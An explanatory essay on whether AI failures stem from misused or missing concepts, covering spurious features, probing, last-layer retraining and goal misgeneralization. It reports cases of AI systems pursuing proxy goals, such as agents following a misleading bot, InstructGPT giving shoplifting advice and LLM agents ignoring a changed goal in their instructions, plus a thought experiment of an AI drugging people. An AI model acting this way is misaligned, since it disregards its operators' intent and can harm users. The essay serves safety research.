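# Misused Concepts and Missing Concepts as Causes of AI Misbehavior

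## What it means for a model to have a concept, and two ways to fail

A machine-learning model can do well on its training data and then misbehave in a new situation for at least two reasons. It may have the concept that the situation calls for but apply it wrongly or not at all, or it may never have formed the concept. The difference matters to anyone repairing or supervising the model, but they often cannot tell from the wrong answer alone which cause produced it.

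Waterbirds, a standard example from image recognition, is a collection of pictures that combine photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. The task is to sort waterbirds from landbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a training set of 4,795 pictures. In all but 240 of them, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the right answer. The background is a spurious feature, which usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Classifiers that learn from these pictures often call a waterbird on land a landbird. This error could occur because the classifier registers the bird's shape but gives the background more weight, or because it registers only the background.

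A neural network such as this classifier is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers. Training feeds the network examples and gradually adjusts those numbers until its answers agree with the labels. When the trained network receives a picture, its earlier layers turn the pixels into a pattern of internal activity, called the representation. The later part of the network, called the readout, turns that pattern into an answer. A concept is a distinction a model can draw between inputs or situations, encoded in some pattern of its internal activity. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data. A waterbird in a forest is a mild case, because the training set contains a few such pictures, but too few to affect the total error much.

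Definitions of a concept differ in how much a pattern must do to count as one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates four properties. An internal state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the task, it may be in a format that later stages can process, and later stages may use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For instance, the signal that leaves the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but that identity becomes easy to read off only after further processing.

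Some accounts say that a model has a concept only if it uses it. The 2023 text of *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* requires both that a part of the model become active for instances of the concept and that removing or altering that part change the concept's role in the prediction. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply similar criteria to a pattern that researchers found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern was active for images of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its strongest activity only for that bridge. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Requiring use is too strict for diagnosis, though. A concept that a model carries but ignores has no effect on the output,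 so a strict definition would count it as absent and hide the difference between a missing concept and an unused one. It is more useful to ask whether the representation contains the distinction, and to treat its influence on behavior as a separate question.

### Features and weights

A simple formula captures the difference. Let φ(x) be the representation of an input x, written as a list of numbers, and let w be the list of weights that the readout gives to those numbers. The model's score is

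w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

and a positive score means "waterbird". A misused concept is one that the model represents but applies in the wrong place, gives the wrong weight or ignores: φ is adequate and w is wrong. A missing concept is one that the task needs and the representation does not contain: φ gives the same value to cases that should differ, and no choice of w can help.

The formula is crude, but it roughly matches what happens on this dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a classifier's scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. Theorists use the same two-part form. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyzes a network f(x) = xWb, in which W learns the features and b is a last layer that can be retrained separately.

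Suppose φ has two coordinates, bird shape and background. Shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. With w = (0.2, 1.0), a waterbird on land scores 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × (−1) = −0.8, so the model misclassifies it as a landbird. With w = (1, 0) and the same representation, the picture scores +1, which is correct. The last column of the table shows a model without the shape coordinate.

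| Picture | φ | w = (0.2, 1.0) | w = (1, 0) | Background only, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (+1, +1) | +1.2 | +1 | +1 |
| Waterbird on land | (+1, −1) | −0.8 (wrong) | +1 | −1 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, +1) | +0.8 (wrong) | −1 | +1 (wrong) |

Without the shape coordinate, a waterbird on land and a landbird on land both have φ = −1. Both score −w for any weight w, and adding a constant shifts both scores by the same amount. The model therefore gives both birds the same label and always mislabels one of them.

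The model that underweights shape and the model that lacks it give the same labels on all four kinds of picture. Both are right on 95 percent of the training set, because the background matches the label that often. The models differ only in the size of their scores, which a user who sees only the labels cannot observe.

Failures resembling each column occur in real networks. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about images on 197 pairs of pictures. Each pair contained an original and a copy edited to change a count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. One small model answered correctly on 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited copies. Yet in about half of the cases where it wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal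 activity) could recover the true count from a middle layer. A misused concept is the natural diagnosis for those cases. The diagnosis for the other half remains open, because a probe can miss a distinction that the model represents.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports a similar gap in six models. On 83 examples, probes on the models' image encoders detected whether the relevant part of the picture was blurred with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, but the blur changed the models' answers in only 2 to 11 percent of cases. Zhang concludes that the fault lies in routing, not representation. This evidence is weaker than that for the ostriches because an encoder could register blur without registering the detail that the question asks about. Zhang also chose the examples because the blur hardly moved one model's output, which partly explains why so few answers changed.

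The clearest case of a nearly missing concept comes from an older experiment on artificial data. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which a network can find only by combining digits nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. When the easy feature matched it only 80 percent of the time, the networks still relied on the easy one, and the hard feature became difficult to recover from their final hidden layer, even with nonlinear decoders. Single digits from the hard feature's half of the string could still be decoded with roughly 80 percent accuracy, so the networks had kept the digits but failed to combine them into the feature.

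### Concepts that fit only the familiar cases

So far, the "bird shape" coordinate has measured exactly what the designer intended. Suppose it instead measures something similar, such as whether the bird has webbed feet. Ducks and gulls have webbed feet and sparrows don't, so the coordinate still separates waterbirds from landbirds perfectly in training. But a heron, a wading bird with very little webbing, gets a −1. With w = (1, 0), the weights that solved the earlier problem, the model misclassifies the heron as a landbird.

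This is a mis-extended concept, which matches the intended concept on familiar cases but departs from it on unusual ones. It does not fit neatly under either of the other two headings, because the intended concept would appear present in a test on ducks and sparrows but absent in a test on herons.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A system earns reward for pictures of happy people. In its data, every image of a smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has the word "sad". The system doesn't need to distinguish the face from the word while the two match. Once it can change the text, it can produce unsmiling faces labeled "happy". The word was a proxy, something that matched the intended goal in training but not later. The essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*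 describes a darker thought experiment, in which an AI that cares about "making people happy" ends up confining people and drugging them with opiates.

Armstrong also points out that a dataset allows many extensions. If every training picture shows a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. But each separate curve of each digit would sort the pictures just as well. Which of these features give different results depends on the inputs the system receives later, so inspecting the training labels cannot settle which concept the system has learned.

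Ordinary tests of understanding may miss the problem too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that when a person gives a good definition of a haiku or a few examples, we credit them with the concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of structured ways. A language model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, in which case a few correct answers are much weaker evidence that it has the concept.

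### Where the formula simplifies

Real readouts are nonlinear, so showing that no w can help does not prove that the information is missing. Let the first coordinate record whether bird and background match, +1 if they do and −1 if they do not, and keep the background as the second coordinate. A waterbird on land is then (−1, −1), a waterbird on water (+1, +1), a landbird on land (+1, −1) and a landbird on water (−1, +1). No weighted sum sorts all four correctly, but the product of the two coordinates does, since it is +1 for both waterbirds and −1 for both landbirds. The coordinates contain the information needed to tell the birds apart, but a linear readout cannot use it. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) makes the same point about image encoders, that a language model can extract nonlinear features that a simple comparison of vectors misses. However,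 if φ gives two inputs exactly the same value, no readout can separate them.

The boundary between φ and w is also a choice. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, turns each picture into a vector, and many systems that answer questions about images are built on its encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of visibly different pictures to which CLIP gave nearly the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. On questions about 150 such pairs, people were right 95.7 percent of the time, and most of the systems tested did worse than chance. These failures suggest a missing concept, but the encoder may still represent the differences between the pictures, because vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are not identical and an encoder produces more than one vector.

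Later that year Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared two systems with the same frozen encoder on pairs of pictures that differ in whether an object is to the left or the right of another. CLIP got both pictures in a pair right 1.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. LLaVA-1.5, which passes the encoder's output to a language model, got 93.2 percent. CLIP uses a single summary vector, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 vectors for separate patches of the picture. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone, it scored 8.7 percent, against 68.9 percent for a comparable version with all the patches. The left–right distinction was present in the patches but close to unusable in the summary, so anyone who claims that a concept is missing has to specify the layer at which it is missing.

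Having a concept can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the shape coordinate is faint and noisy, with a value of ε for a waterbird and −ε for a landbird, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. A readout that relies on this coordinate alone is right about 84 percent of the time when ε/σ is 1, about 54 percent when it is 0.1, and half the time when it is 0. Giving the coordinate a larger weight does not help, because that magnifies the noise along with the signal. A missing concept is then the extreme case, where ε/σ is 0. *Freeze then Train* gives a related condition in which ordinary training guarantees features good enough for a retrained last layer only when the core features are less noisy than the spurious ones. It is disputed whether the two causes therefore differ only in degree.

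A faint signal also calls for some caution, because a complex concept can leave a weak trace and still contribute meaningfully to the computation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones.

### The order of diagnosis

The two causes may call for different repairs and different monitors. If the classifier underweights shape, a developer can leave the representation alone and retrain the readout on a small set of pictures in which bird and background vary independently. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the success of such retraining mainly to smaller last-layer weights on the spurious features, which is a change in w. If shape is missing, retraining the readout cannot supply it, and the developer needs data, a training objective or an architecture that makes the network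 form the distinction. A monitor that reads internal activity can track a concept that the model represents, but if the concept is missing, the monitor must use information from outside the model.

The first step in diagnosis is to classify the model's behavior. In goal misgeneralization, the model stays competent out of distribution but pursues something other than the intended goal. In capability misgeneralization, it loses the competence it showed in training. The second step is to test whether the model has the concept, usually with a probe. The third is to test whether the concept drives behavior, for example by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's internal activity and watching the output. The last step is to choose a fix and a monitor. Classifying behavior requires only the model's outputs, but probing requires access to its internal activity and steering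 requires the ability to change that activity, so someone who can see only outputs has to infer the cause from behavior.

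## Sorting a failure by behavior: wrong goal or lost ability

A developer who can see only the system's behavior first tries to work out whether it still acted competently in the new situation and, if so, what goal its actions served.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one agent that failed in both ways. In a simulated 3D world full of obstacles, the agent must visit colored spheres in an order that changes with each episode. Visiting the right sphere earns reward, and visiting a wrong one loses it. During training, the agent was often paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is capability misgeneralization. When they instead paired it with a bot that always took a wrong order, it avoided obstacles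 as well as before but followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next, which is goal misgeneralization. The second failure was worse. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the misleading bot ended well below zero.

### The formal definition

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions, assigns a number to every step based on the state before it, the action, and the state after it. The reward function R that the designers train the system on is the intended objective. If the system later acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function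 R′, R′ is its behavioral objective.

The definition compares two explanations of the system's trajectory τ, the full sequence of its states and actions. The system may be an agent, which pursues some objective, or a device, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is a weighted average over many candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

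p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The agent mixture p_agt(τ) sums over candidate reward functions R. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight of R before anyone observes the behavior, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce τ. A common choice makes p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, so trajectories with more reward are more likely. The device mixture p_dev(τ) sums over fixed rules d with prior weights η_dev(d), and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability of τ when rule d runs in the environment.

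A system undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. Bayes' rule then gives the likely behavioral objectives: η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with walkers whose behavior they had written by hand. A walker that always went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a walker that had memorized one path to the goal and otherwise moved at random. A walker that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999, so only the low-reward condition separates success from goal misgeneralization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never define "low" formally. In a borderline case, the classification may depend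 on whether the system's reward is compared with its training reward, the reward from random behavior or the best possible score.

The low-reward condition also helps rule out a faulty reward, which is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem goal misspecification, meaning that the goal a developer or user sets is an imperfect proxy for what they want. A model that exploits a faulty reward scores well on it despite behaving badly, whereas a model whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

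The mixtures are hard to use outside small grids, because choosing a sensible prior over objectives is difficult and the computation quickly becomes intractable. For their larger experiments, Langosco and colleagues instead guessed a plausible behavioral objective and looked for behavior that fitted it.

### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

These experiments used games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places after training, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Agents missed the coin much less often if it had been in a random place in 2 percent of their training levels.

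An experiment in a maze had a similar result. The agent, a mouse, learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Training with the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner helped somewhat, but agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

In another maze with no such positional clue, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in random places, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target's color but not its shape, 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers intended, since nothing in training favored either choice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*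 (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for training that fits more than one goal, and shows that such training may produce an agent that pursues an unintended goal.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory, which it already owned. Its concept of a key may have been too broad, covering any picture of a key and not only those it could still collect.

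The 2 percent figure from CoinRun does not apply to every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built similar mazes and varied the share of training levels in which the goal and the proxy differed. Under standard training, agents kept pursuing the proxy in the corner maze and in keys and chests until that share reached about 10 percent. In a third maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 percent was enough to stop them. Some threshold like this is expected, because an agent that always pursues the proxy loses reward only on the rare levels where the proxy fails, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum can leave the agent still pursuing it.

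### Two checks

A low score in the new situation fits either class of failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore made two further measurements before calling a result goal misgeneralization:

- **Return where goal and proxy agree.** A high return on these levels shows that the agent has learned the basic skills. If the return is low even here, the trouble began before the goal and the proxy came apart.
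- **Return measured by the suspected proxy.** The researchers scored the agent on the levels where goal and proxy disagree, but as if the proxy were the goal. In the corner maze, for example, it got a point for reaching the corner. If this score is high while the true score is low, the skills have survived and serve the proxy.

Their agents did well on both. The researchers had no clean proxy reward for keys and chests, so they counted the keys an agent carried. The test levels had only three chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably collecting too many.

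A low score on the suspected proxy is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lost its ability or the developer may have guessed the wrong proxy. In CoinRun, for instance, "go right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behavior until someone changes the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

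Testing many alternatives reduces reliance on a single guess. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in a maze, some of them on two such objects in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. In 89.73 percent of the pairs held back for testing, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never had to choose between in training. Shape usually mattered more than color, contrary to the gem-or-line result, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. A developer can't safely assume that a proxy found in one agent will appear in another with a different training history.

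### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a case of goal misgeneralization in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then asked the right number of questions for expressions with one or three unknowns, but it asked a needless question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied. It could still do the arithmetic and hold the dialogue, and its behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

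Other cases are less clear. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative whatever the question, but OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters rewarded answers like this one, the reward was at fault. In the online discussion *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers recalls an experiment they left out of the paper. The researchers suspected that a model that had learned to summarize news would invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", with no sign that it was competently pursuing a wrong goal.

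More recent work applies the same idea to other proxies. OpenAI's alignment blog treats the grading process as a possible proxy, since a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment that used different writing styles for harmful and harmless prompts. The models came to rely on style rather than safety principles.

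Language-model agents usually take their goal from written instructions, so a test can change the goal without any retraining. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models from 2024 and 2025 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, either high profits or low emissions, and no stock served both. The researchers measured drift from the assigned goal as

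GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total

where B_system is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_misaligned is the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and B_total is the whole budget. A score of 0 means full pursuit of the assigned goal and 1 means full pursuit of the rival, so the measure includes the proxy check. A score near 0.5 suggests that the agent is pursuing neither goal well.

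Every model except GPT-4o-mini kept its drift close to 0 for 30 steps, despite a stream of messages that favored the rival goal. The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already let drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

The clearest wrong-goal behavior came from another test, in which the researchers changed the goal in the instructions from profits to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. Hybrid strategies were very rare, so these agents were competent at the old goal. Menon and colleagues suggest that the models either did not register the change or disregarded it in favor of what they had done so far. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched readily when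 it could reason before acting, which suggests that the new instruction was available to it, but the standard version may still not have registered it.

Another test is hard to sort. GPT-4o-mini was supposed to favor low emissions for a while and then return to profits, and newer models took over from it some time after the switch was due. Most of them identified profit as the current goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift. It also resembles lost ability, since the models named the right goal and had pursued it perfectly in other settings.

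Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a milder bias. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate text versions of grid mazes. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward the key, but it reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs. Its true score was high and its proxy score was low, so this was distraction rather than goal misgeneralization.

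### Why behavior does not settle the cause

The CoinRun agent may run past the coin because it represents the coin but gives it no weight, or because its representation doesn't distinguish the coin from the scenery. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward after they made the coin invisible. The critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent also assigned about the same value to scenes with and without a coin (n = 950). But their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had a weak influence. This evidence concerns only the coin's effect on the network's outputs, so it fits both explanations. The success of the 2 percent remedy doesn't distinguish between them either, because those agents trained on the varied levels from the start and may have learned to recognize coins only because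 those levels made this useful.

Behavior on related inputs sometimes provides a clue. Given −1 + g, Gopher asked for g and not for 1, so it could apparently tell a variable from a number. A misused concept is therefore the more likely explanation of its question "What's 6?"

In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, a flight-booking assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether any of it is at night. The user's true weights are (−1, −5, −3). In both training examples the user took the only nonstop flight, and the weights (1, −5, 2) predict those choices equally well. An assistant that learns these weights will favor expensive night flights. This is a misused concept because the assistant has adequate features but the wrong weights.

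Now suppose the user wants as few daytime flights as possible, and the cheapest option has always had the fewest. The assistant learns to minimize cost, and keeps doing so when cheap flights start leaving in the daytime. Changing the three weights can't fix this, because the assistant has no feature that counts daytime flights. Both assistants competently pursue the wrong goal, but only this one lacks the concept it needs.

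Lost ability can have either cause too. The table classifies failures by behavior in its rows and by cause in its columns.

| | Misused concept | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong goal** | The flight assistant represents cost and night flights but gives both the wrong sign. | The flight assistant minimizes cost because it has no feature for daytime flights. |
| **Lost ability** | A trading agent names the right goal and invests new money accordingly, but leaves inherited money in the wrong stocks. | A grid walker has memorized one path and moves at random when it starts anywhere else. |

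The cause is certain in three of the cells because someone specified each system by hand. The trading agent's placement is a judgment based on its outputs. An agent that names the right goal probably represents it, but it may also have adopted another, such as leaving existing investments alone.

Two definitions of goal misgeneralization classify the upper right cell differently. Langosco and colleagues require only goal-directed behavior and low reward, so the assistant without the daytime feature qualifies. Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task well. They count changing the weights as tuning, but they don't count adding a feature. By their definition, this assistant has a capability failure, however competently it finds cheap flights. Applying their definition therefore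 requires knowing something about the cause of the failure as well as the behavior.

Arghal and colleagues show how much examining an agent's internals can add to observing its behavior. Their agent chose the best move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids but 79 percent on the largest, which looks like declining ability if we observe only its behavior. They trained a probe to reconstruct the agent's internal map of the grid. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map, so inaccurate information may explain many of the errors, and poor use of good information may explain some of the rest. The split is uncertain because the probe also makes mistakes. Across grid sizes, the agent's moves were optimal about 87 percent of the time on the real grid but only 82.5 percent on the reconstructed map, so at least some of the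 errors in the map probably came from the probe rather than the agent.

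## Testing whether the concept is represented inside the model

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, but we can't tell from this behavior whether it represented the coin at all. A developer with access to the network can test this with a probe, which computes a score v·h + b from the network's internal activity h at some layer. Training adjusts only the list of weights v and the constant b, not the network. If the score is reliably positive for scenes with a coin and negative for scenes without one, the activity at that layer contains information about whether a coin is present.

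The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect examples in which the concept varies and its usual companions do not. For the coin, this means scenes with and without a coin that otherwise have the same walls, enemies and agent position.
2. Run the examples through the network and record the activity at each layer.
3. Fit a simple classifier for each layer. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(v·h + b)), and adjusts v and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.
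4. Test the classifier on new examples, including some from a different setting.
5. Compare the result with controls that show how well a probe can do for other reasons.

Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, applied most of these steps to six language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tested whether a model that reads a math question represents the misconception behind a wrong answer. For example, students solving 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7 may choose 2 ≤ n if they use the same operation where they need its inverse. On topics that were not in the probes' training data, linear probes identified the right misconception out of 23 in 41 to 47 percent of cases. Always naming the most common misconception would be right 9.6 percent of the time.

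The first step is the hardest to complete. Probes did almost as well when given only the question, without the wrong answer. The models may represent likely errors while processing the question, but the probes may also rely on features of the question that tend to occur with certain errors.

### Waterbirds and the last layer

To test whether a network had the concept of a bird, Kirichenko and colleagues trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label in every picture. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network handles worst, was only 38.4 percent. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached about 94 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained on gray pictures. A gray background adds roughly the same amount to every picture's score, so the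 bird determines the answer. The network could therefore tell the birds apart, although its training had never required this.

Removing a companion feature can also give misleading results, because the model still processes the blank area as input. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network trained to tell a 0 from a 1 may treat an empty image as a 1, since a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0.

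Their second test, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the last layer on balanced data. They used logistic regression to fit the new weights on about 500 pictures, divided equally among the four combinations. Because there were 2,048 features and so few pictures, they added a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

The new layer is a probe for the bird. It can only combine features that the network already computes, so if it succeeds on new pictures, those features must contain the distinction. The new layer can also repair the network by replacing its last layer, which is a weighted sum of the same form. A probe on an earlier layer can't repair the network this way, because it takes that layer's features as input without changing the network's answers.

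The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after retraining. The first two rows come from different training runs than the 38.4 percent result. ColorMNIST is a set of colored digits in which color is the spurious feature. Guessing would give 20 percent accuracy on it.

| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background matches in 95% of pictures | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, background always matches | 31.9% | 89.9% |
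| Waterbirds, 95% match, no earlier training on other pictures | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| ColorMNIST, color always matches | 0% | 77.3% |

The model could not have learned the concept from the balanced pictures alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on those pictures, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6 percent.

The third row of the table shows that the concept came mostly from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs on which the networks in the first two rows had already trained. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7 percent with a new last layer, while networks that started from random weights did poorly even after retraining. The Waterbirds result is therefore good evidence that the concept was present, but weak evidence that networks learn a core feature when a spurious one predicts the label perfectly. Waterbirds may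 also be too small to teach a network about birds. On a much larger set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognize blond hair and gender was the spurious feature, networks without earlier training went from 39.8 to 85.0 percent after retraining.

### Dominoes and the limits of retraining

Dominoes is a stricter test because the networks start from random weights. Each picture has a 0 or a 1 in its top half and a harder image in its bottom half, and the bottom image determines the label. The bottom image is a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third, called MNIST-CIFAR. When the top digit matched the label in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent in all three versions. Retraining the last layer recovered the bottom digit and the clothing well, but not the vehicles. When the top digit matched the label in only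 99 percent of training pictures, retraining recovered the bottom feature in all three versions.

As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digit alone, so the networks never saw the bottom images, and then fitted a new last layer to complete dominoes. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5 percent for the second digit, 92.1 percent for clothing and 61.4 percent for vehicles. Networks trained on dominoes with a perfect correlation beat the control only on the second digit, where they reached 99 percent. For clothing, the features a network learns from zeros and ones happen to separate coats from dresses. A developer who only wants to repair the network can still use these features, but they do not show that the network learned about clothing.

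*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) found that a network may keep a broad distinction and largely lose a finer one. The training pictures showed automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, each with a digit that appeared with only one type of vehicle and one type of animal. A network could use the digit to narrow the label to two classes, such as automobile or cat, and then needed only to tell a vehicle from an animal. On test pictures with every combination of digit and class, the network told vehicles from animals 96.83 percent of the time but chose the right class only 49.24 percent of the time. A network that could make only the broad distinction and guessed the rest would score about 50 percent. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy to 68.12 percent, so some trace of the finer distinction was present, but this was still far below the 87.75 percent of a network trained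 without digits. Part of that trace may come from features that transfer by chance, as in the experiment with networks trained on digits alone.

Noise can also spoil the features. In the two-layer linear model of *Freeze then Train*, the best fit to the training data gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

where η_core is the standard deviation of the noise in the link between core feature and label, and η_spu is that of the noise in the spurious feature. Retraining has to scale up the last layer to make up for a small α, and this also amplifies the noise from the spurious feature. If η_spu is twice η_core, α is 0.8, and after long training the error with a new last layer is at most 1.25 times the best possible. If η_core is twice η_spu, α is 0.2 and the guarantee no longer holds. In experiments on Dominoes with noisy core features, training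 left the network with worse features than it had before. Waterbirds is a favorable case, because the labels always match the birds but the backgrounds mismatch 5 percent of the time.

Retraining works best when different neurons carry the core and spurious features, because the new layer can then ignore the spurious ones. *Complexity Matters* reports such a separation in networks trained on artificial data and on several image datasets, but the separation is not always complete. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign cases showed a colored patch on the patient's skin, and no malignant case did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38 to 85.84 percent, but accuracy on benign lesions without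 a patch fell from 94.29 to 77.72 percent. Some neurons the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

After retraining, the network was still more accurate on pictures with a patch than on those without, for both benign and malignant lesions. If it merely treated the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, the patch should have hurt accuracy on malignant ones. Le and colleagues had to paste patches into the malignant pictures digitally, so the new layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

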